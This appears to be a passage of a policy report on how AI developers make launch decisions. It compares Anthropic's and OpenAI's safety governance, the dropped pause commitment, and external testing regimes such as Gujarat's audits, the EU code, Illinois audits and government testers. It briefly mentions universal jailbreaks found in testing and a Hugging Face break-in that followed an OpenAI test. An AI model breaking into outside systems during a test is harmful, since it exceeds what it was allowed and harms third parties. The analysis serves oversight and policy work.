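Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has the chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do about a model. The officer also approves relevant launches, reviews major contracts and oversees the resources for safety work. The policy does not specify who appoints the officer or what happens if the two disagree. If the chief executive could replace the officer, the officer would have much less power than the title suggests.

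The two base their decision on a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months rather than with each model. A significantly more capable model needs its own published risk analysis when it goes on sale. For smaller releases, the officer may have to rely on an older report.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has power over the board, not individual launches. Its one major formal power is to elect a majority of the directors, according to *Anthropic prepares to give CEO Amodei, other founders supervoting shares*. The trust and the board normally receive a Risk Report only after the chief executive and the officer have approved it. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to demand an outside review, but reviewers have 30 days to comment, and a launch can go ahead before they finish. The trust could later replace directors who tolerated a reckless launch, but that would not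 recall the model.

Anthropic makes a bad decision hard to hide. At least 200 employees see the full Risk Report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, including to an executive who doesn't answer to the officer. The board gets quarterly updates on the staff reports.

| | Safety Advisory Group (OpenAI) | Safety and Security Committee (OpenAI) | Responsible Scaling Officer (Anthropic) | Long-Term Benefit Trust (Anthropic) |
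|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power over a launch | Recommends | Can halt it | Approves it, with the chief executive | Usually none directly |
| Who appoints its members | OpenAI's leadership | The nonprofit's board | Not stated in the policy | Existing trustees |
| If it has not decided | The launch can go ahead | The launch should stop, if approval is required | The launch should stop | The launch can go ahead |
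| Who can overrule it | The chief executive or a delegate | Presumably the nonprofit's full board | Not stated in the policy | Founders and employees acting together |
| Known delays | None | Two formal requests, and others caused by questions | None | None |

Anthropic has said that it delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security, but not who made that decision.

### When a rival is less careful

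Both companies plan for the possibility that a competitor will release a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own safeguard requirements, but only after rigorously confirming what the rival has done. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

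The condition about overall risk matters most. Suppose 1,000 criminals each try both models. The rival's safeguards stop 50% of them and OpenAI's stop 99%. If success with one model is independent of success with the other, 505 criminals get help from at least one. If OpenAI weakens its safeguards so that they stop only 60%, they are still stronger than the rival's, but 700 criminals now get help. The total would be 500 both before and after the change only if everyone who could get past OpenAI's safeguards could also get past the rival's. OpenAI would have to work out which case applied, probably while losing customers to the rival.

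Anthropic used to make a firmer promise, and in 2024 it restated a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. According to the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, Sarah Myers West of the institute, a research group critical of the industry, understood this to mean that Anthropic would stop building models if their abilities outstripped its control over them. The promise left some room for interpretation. In the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic allowed for a period when it could not yet apply the required safeguards, and promised to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime.

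In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the unilateral commitment. It argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company paused alone, it said, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following unilaterally".

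Anthropic still promises to delay highly capable models in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures, it will wait until its own are at least as good. A company loses the least by waiting in these situations. In a close race against a careless rival, it promises only to "strongly consider" a pause.

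An example with invented numbers shows when Anthropic's argument works. Suppose a careful company has a 70% chance of leading the field and a careless rival has a 30% chance. The risk of catastrophe is 5% if the careful company leads and 10% if the rival does, so the overall risk is 6.5%. A delay would cut the risk if the careful company leads to 4%, but it would also reduce that company's chance of leading.

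| Effect of the delay | Overall risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No delay | 6.5% |
| Chance of leading falls to 60% | 6.4% |
| Chance of leading falls to 55% | 6.7% |

The delay is therefore worthwhile only if the company loses little of its lead. If the rival were just as careful, with a 5% risk, the delay would reduce the overall risk from 5% to 4.4% even if the company's chance of leading fell to 60%. So the argument for launching without delay depends heavily on the company's belief that it is more careful than its rivals, and every company has reason to believe that about itself.

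Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that its staff were "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought no rival would act as responsibly, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic gave up its promise to pause before the promise had been tested. Its policy acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals carried on, "has not yet arisen".

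The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, cited the dropped commitment when it organised a statement criticising Anthropic in November 2026. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks Anthropic's policies have always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm chatbots do now, as she says in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*.

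Anthropic can reply that an honest, limited promise is better than a broader one it would break under pressure. It has also made it harder to use rivals as an excuse. If that argument is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report, and Anthropic must explain how it compared itself with competitors. Even so, people who relied on the old promise can no longer expect a pause in the situation where they would most want one.

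### Shares, pressure and tests fixed in advance

People inside a company often own its shares. Suppose a safety officer has $5 million in company shares, and a delay would lower the price by 2%. Objecting would cost the officer $100,000. If launching has a 1% chance of causing a failure that halves the price, the expected loss from staying quiet is only $25,000. An IPO makes such losses visible every day. SAN suggested that analysts might judge Anthropic "slow and too safe" if OpenAI released a better model first.

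A company could pay its safety officer in cash, or stop the officer from selling shares for several years. If the share price had recovered from the delay by the time the officer could sell, only the $25,000 would count, and the shares would give the officer a reason to be cautious. OpenAI's rule that directors ignore shareholders' financial interests is cheaper but harder to enforce, because nobody can see what a director was thinking. Even directors and trustees without shares may want to keep their positions or stay on good terms with the executives they see every month.

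Repeated requests can also weaken a veto. If a committee has a 20% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model each time it considers it, and each decision is independent, the model has a 67% chance of being approved at least once in five requests. Mulloy's waivers had a similar effect, because each safe flight made the next waiver easier to justify. A company could require new evidence before anyone resubmits a model, and count the requests.

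The company could also set the test criteria before it sets the launch date. Managers might agree in March that a model due in the autumn must get through 3,000 test sessions without a severe failure, which would put the failure rate below about 0.1%. If the model had one severe failure in September, they would have to delay the launch or openly change the rule. Without the rule, they could decide that one failure was acceptable.

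OpenAI already sets scores in advance that indicate when a model may have become dangerous, although its advisers can weigh other evidence. Anthropic stopped relying on prespecified tests in 2024, arguing that they might miss new dangers or be stricter than necessary, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Those are good reasons not to approve a model just because it passed an old test, but a company can still treat a failure on one as a reason to stop. Under the California agreement, OpenAI's committee can halt a model even if it meets every threshold. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI also promised to let testers' judgment block a launch.

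Fixed criteria protect a launch decision only if someone who isn't responsible for the schedule controls exceptions to them, as the Columbia investigators proposed, and if the company writes the criteria in time. In April 2025, OpenAI said it expected to update its framework before it had a model with "Critical" abilities. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), although it had already concluded that Astra might have reached that level. It released Astra 16 days later.

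## Testing and audits that the developer does not control

A committee or officer with the power to stop a launch still needs evidence, and most of it comes from the company's own staff. External testers can give a second opinion, but a developer that doesn't want bad news has several ways to influence what they find and what the public hears.

### How a developer can influence its testers

A developer usually chooses its external testers, pays them, decides how much time and access they get, and has some control over what they publish.

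A developer that chooses its testers can avoid the strict ones. Testers know this, so a reputation for leniency can bring in work.

A tester paid by a developer has a reason to keep that developer happy. Suppose a testing firm earns $2 million a year from one developer and expects to keep the contract for five years. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the contract by 20 percentage points, writing one costs the firm $2 million on average, which is a year's fees. Credit-rating agencies have the same conflict of interest when they charge the companies they rate. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies, one that charged companies and one that charged investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency that charged companies seemed to have more business at stake.

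Even an honest tester can miss a serious flaw when time or access is limited. Apollo Research, for example, had three days to test GPT-6 Astra.

A developer that controls publication can select which reports to release, just as others select takes of a demonstration or benchmark scores. Suppose a model has a flaw that each tester has a 50% chance of finding. A developer that hires three testers and can keep their reports private has an 88% chance of getting at least one clean report to publish.

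A reform can remove one of these kinds of control but leave the others. A government laboratory doesn't need the developer's money, but it will find little if it gets the model only two days before launch. A private firm with months of access may still go easy on a client that can replace it.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when a company loses most of this control comes from factories. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit from a firm that the plant hires and pays. The regulator could strike off dishonest auditors, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Some auditors were probably still skipping some readings, since plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant.

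Duflo and her colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put about half of the plants under new rules:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees
- engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, typically ten days later
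- in the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end, the engineers also took readings at a sample of these plants to check how honestly those auditors had reported.

The auditors' reports were often false. For fine particles from boilers, auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the legal limit, while the engineers found that 59% were. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Hiring better auditors does not fully explain the improvement, because audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more pollution at the plants under the new ones.

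About six months after the last audits, the plants under the new rules were also polluting less than the other plants, by 0.21 standard deviations (95% confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.41). A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and the estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the highest readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit.

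The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the reformed group got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests they helped, but the researchers did not randomise that part. They also warned that the effect might fade over time if the engineers began to collude with the auditors.

### Which parts would work for AI

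Random assignment, a flat fee and a central fund don't depend on what the auditor is measuring, so an AI scheme could copy them directly. But it would have far fewer testers to draw from than Gujarat, which had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. If only three teams in the world can test a model's knowledge of viruses, a developer can get to know all of them.

Rechecking is harder to copy in AI testing, although automated tests allow it. In Gujarat, a second team could put the same kind of instrument in the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit. A second team could similarly rerun a fifth of the questions in an automated AI test and expect nearly the same score. This is easier in one respect, because a saved checkpoint doesn't change between visits as a factory's smoke does.

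The results of trying to break a model's safeguards depend on the tester's skill and ideas. A second team may find a jailbreak that the first team missed even if the first team was honest and diligent. If both teams find nothing, they may both have tested poorly. Paying testers for agreeing with each other could discourage them from trying anything unusual. A bonus for each serious flaw that another team can reproduce would be better, though testers might then neglect the dull work of confirming that a safeguard holds.

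Gujarat also had a regulator that could shut a plant down. Truthful reports about an AI model will change a developer's behaviour only if an unfavourable report has negative consequences for the developer.

### What the EU code requires

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Developers can use a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, to show how they comply. The appendices to its safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, contain unusually specific rules on testing.

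Developers that sign the code must have independent external evaluators, as well as their own staff, test a model for these risks. An evaluator counts as independent if it has no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer and reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control. The code does not specify how large a fee creates dependence. The developer still picks the evaluator but must explain its choice to the EU's AI Office, which oversees these models.

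Both internal and external testers must get adequate access, which can include the model's written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough computing power, staff and engineering help. Testers should have relevant qualifications, such as a doctorate, a widely used test of their own or three years' experience in the field. The code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of enough time for most risks and methods, not as a fixed minimum. The 20 days include designing and debugging the tests, and they don't have to start when the final version arrives. Apollo's three days with Astra were far fewer than in the example, but they would not automatically breach the code.

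A developer can skip external testing in two situations. The first is when it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the developer must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. A developer can therefore release small updates without a month of testing, but it makes the comparison itself, and weak elicitation could make a more dangerous model look similar to the old one.

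The rules protect publication more strongly after release than before it. Developers must give some independent evaluators free access to models on the market, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Evaluators who test a model before release are supposed to control their own reports, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, so a restrictive contract could still keep a report private. The AI Office receives the developer's full risk report by the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the office accepts an interim version.

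CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, complained in March 2025 that the third draft of the code still included burdensome external risk assessments. The objection has some basis in the AI Act, whose preamble refers to "internal or independent external testing", which seems to let a company do the testing itself. The final code kept both the external tests and the exemptions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused, arguing that it went well beyond the Act.

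A company must comply with the Act whether or not it signs, and its signature is not conclusive proof that it complies. The Act allowed the European Commission to enforce these duties from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At the $2 billion in monthly revenue that OpenAI reported in March, 3% would be about $720 million. The Act also lets the Commission appoint its own experts to evaluate a model, so the developer would not choose the tester. But this is a power to investigate, and a developer doesn't have to wait for an evaluation before launching a model.

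### Illinois and the audit of whole companies

Illinois has gone further than California and New York by requiring annual audits under SB 315. The bill passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The audits start in 2028 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). A developer that fails to get one can face a penalty of up to $1 million, rising to $3 million for later violations.

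Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer hires and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer can still hire a different auditor the next year, a weakness that Gujarat's old audit system shared.

The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. To protect secrets, the developer may require the auditor to work on the developer's premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions itself but must describe and justify them.

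An Illinois auditor checks whether the company has followed the law and its own safety framework, not whether a particular model is safe. If a framework promised only two days of testing for each model, a company that tested for two days could pass. Because the audit is annual, it won't delay a launch. It could still discourage a company from quietly breaking its own rules before a share sale, since an outsider would later review the records.

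Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, wants more demanding audits. In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit think tank that aims to make outside audits of leading AI companies "effective and universal" (Brundage, *The Launch of AVERI*). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a detailed proposal he wrote with colleagues from dozens of organisations, defines an audit as rigorous checking of a developer's safety and security claims, and of its systems and practices, using "deep, secure access to non-public information". *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* describes AVERI's proposed levels of assurance for audits, which run from limited to very high, with more access at each level. Readers could then tell whether an auditor had spent a week with a model or had seen the company's internal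 records.

AVERI also argues that auditors should examine AI developers, not just individual models, an idea that Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed on the podcast *Scaling Laws*. Such audits could uncover problems that no test of a finished model would reveal, such as OpenAI's decision to continue the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

Without a law, business customers and insurers might push for such audits, The Decoder reported. Insurers are a promising source of pressure because they lose money if a lenient auditor misses something. But if a policy pays out at most $500 million, the insurer has no financial reason to care whether an accident does $1 billion of damage or $20 billion. AVERI may also have a conflict of interest, since the $7.5 million it raised included donations from AI company employees. Brundage says those donors want more accountability.

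### Government testers

The British government pays for the work of its AI Security Institute (AISI), so a developer can't threaten to hire a different tester. Government staff can also use secret information about weapons that a private firm would not have. But AISI depends on developers to hand over their models, and it could not properly test the final version of GPT-5.5.

Its US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce. In late 2024, when both bodies had different names, they jointly tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before release, under voluntary agreements.

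In June 2026, President Trump signed an order asking AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). That is about 21 working days, so the longest review under the US order is about as long as the EU code's example of a suitable minimum. The scheme is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*).

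The White House finalised the details in August but had still not released them in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, Tucker (2026) noted that this process could influence how companies develop advanced AI, even though much of it was confidential. Some secrecy makes sense for tests of hacking ability, but outsiders can't tell which models the government has tested, for how long, or whether any company declined. In October, the Federation of American Scientists argued in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) for strengthening the order so that people would not have to trust AI entirely on "institutional faith".

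A company might still find it unwise to refuse a voluntary test, since the government made Anthropic suspend two models in the same month as the order. Governments also have conflicts of interest, because they buy AI systems and want their country's companies to succeed.

None of the arrangements for AI takes all four kinds of control away from the developer. The table includes Gujarat's new rules for comparison:

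| Arrangement | Who chooses the tester | Who pays | Time and access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary private contract | Developer | Developer | Developer decides | Depends on the contract |
| Gujarat's new rules | Researchers, at random | Central fund | Regulator's rules: three visits a year | Auditor reports to the regulator |
| EU code | Developer, with reasons | Not specified | Must be adequate; 20 business days as an example | Tester, within confidentiality limits |
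| Illinois audits | Developer | Developer, whatever the result | All necessary material, but with possible limits on notes and copies | Developer, after redactions |
| UK and US government testing | Government | Government | Largely depends on the developer's cooperation | Varies; the US framework was still secret in September |

### One design from start to finish

A stricter scheme could combine Gujarat's rules with a fixed testing period. Suppose a law creates a public testing body for the five largest developers, which each launch four major models a year. The numbers below are invented.

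Eight weeks before a developer expects to finish a model, the testing body registers a test plan. The plan lists the dangers it covers, the number of attempts and the results that would count as a failure. Publishing the questions would let the developer train on them, so the body publishes only the list of topics and a digital fingerprint of the full plan. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone edits the file. When the body releases the full plan, anyone can check that nobody rewrote it after seeing the results.

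Medicine offers some evidence that registration matters. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked at 55 large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 found a benefit on the main outcome, compared with only two of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance. Other practices also changed over those years, so registration may not explain the whole difference.

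The body then draws two testing teams at random from those with the right skills, leaving out any that have recently worked for the developer. The teams practise on an early checkpoint. They then have 20 working days, starting when the developer delivers both the final version with its safeguards and a version without any.

If training overruns by three weeks, the launch moves back three weeks and the testers still get their full 20 days, so the developer can't save time by delivering late.

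The teams spend the first 15 days on the registered tests and on open-ended attacks. They spend the last five interpreting the results, while a third team repeats a random fifth of the automated tests. On day 14, one team finds a universal jailbreak, and the developer delivers a repaired safeguard at the end of day 18. A change to a safeguard adds only five days of fresh attacks, because restarting the whole testing period after any change would give the developer a reason to leave small flaws unfixed. Further training of the model itself does restart the period. Testing ends on day 23, and the launch is three working days late.

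Testing each launch costs $2 million, or $40 million a year for all 20. The developers each pay $8 million into a central fund, under a formula that doesn't depend on their results. OpenAI takes in that $8 million in about three hours at the revenue it reported in March. Illinois already allows a state agency to charge large developers fees to cover the cost of running its law, though it doesn't use the money to hire auditors.

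On launch day, the testing body publishes the result of every registered test, including any that the teams did not finish. It can temporarily withhold instructions that would help an attacker. If the developer cancels the launch, the body still publishes the results six months later, because otherwise the public would see results only for models that did well enough to go on sale. The body also checks that the model on sale has the same fingerprint as the model it tested, and it needs the right to inspect the developer's servers to do this.

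This design does not give the testers a veto, so a developer could launch on day 24 even if the published results were terrible. To prevent that, a government or a safety committee inside the company would need the power to stop the launch.

### What the design would cost

If each week of delay costs a developer $5 million in sales, the four-week delay costs $20 million per launch, ten times the price of testing. The true cost would be lower, because developers would have spent some of that time testing anyway. Customers would also wait longer for useful products. Urgent security repairs and minor updates would need an exemption, so a developer might try to split a big upgrade into several small ones to avoid the tests. The EU code guards against this by requiring the developer to compare an exempt model with one that has gone through a full assessment or was on the market before the code.

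A common waiting period would also remove one benefit of rushing. Today, a developer that cuts testing from four weeks to one can launch three weeks before a more careful rival. If both have to wait 20 days, neither gains by testing less. But a foreign company outside the scheme would gain four weeks on both, so the scheme would work best if the main AI-producing countries adopted it together.

The 20 launches would each need two teams for about eight weeks, including preparation. That is 320 team-weeks a year, or about seven full-time teams. With ten specialists in each, the scheme would need around 70 people, plus more for rechecks. Even 70 could be hard to find, because few people know both how to elicit a model's abilities and how someone might make a dangerous virus, and AI companies can outbid a public body for them. Random assignment helps even with a small pool. If two of the seven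 teams were lenient, a developer that chose its own testers could hire both every time, while a random draw would pick both for only one launch in 21 on average.

Giving outsiders a model without safeguards creates a security risk. If each team had a 0.5% chance of leaking something important during a test, the chance of at least one leak across the 40 team assignments in a year would be 18%. Testers could work on the developer's own computers instead, but the developer might then watch what they tried and prepare for it. The EU code forbids developers to store or analyse external testers' work without permission. Illinois's limits on note-taking reduce the risk of leaks but make it harder for an auditor to support its conclusions.

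The companies could gradually gain influence over the body that tests them. They would know more about their models than its staff, advise on which tests were realistic, and lobby politicians over its budget. A tester who hoped to work at OpenAI might hesitate to embarrass it, even though a central fund paid for the testing. The body could bar its staff from joining a developer for a year or two after testing its models, but that would make scarce specialists even harder to recruit.
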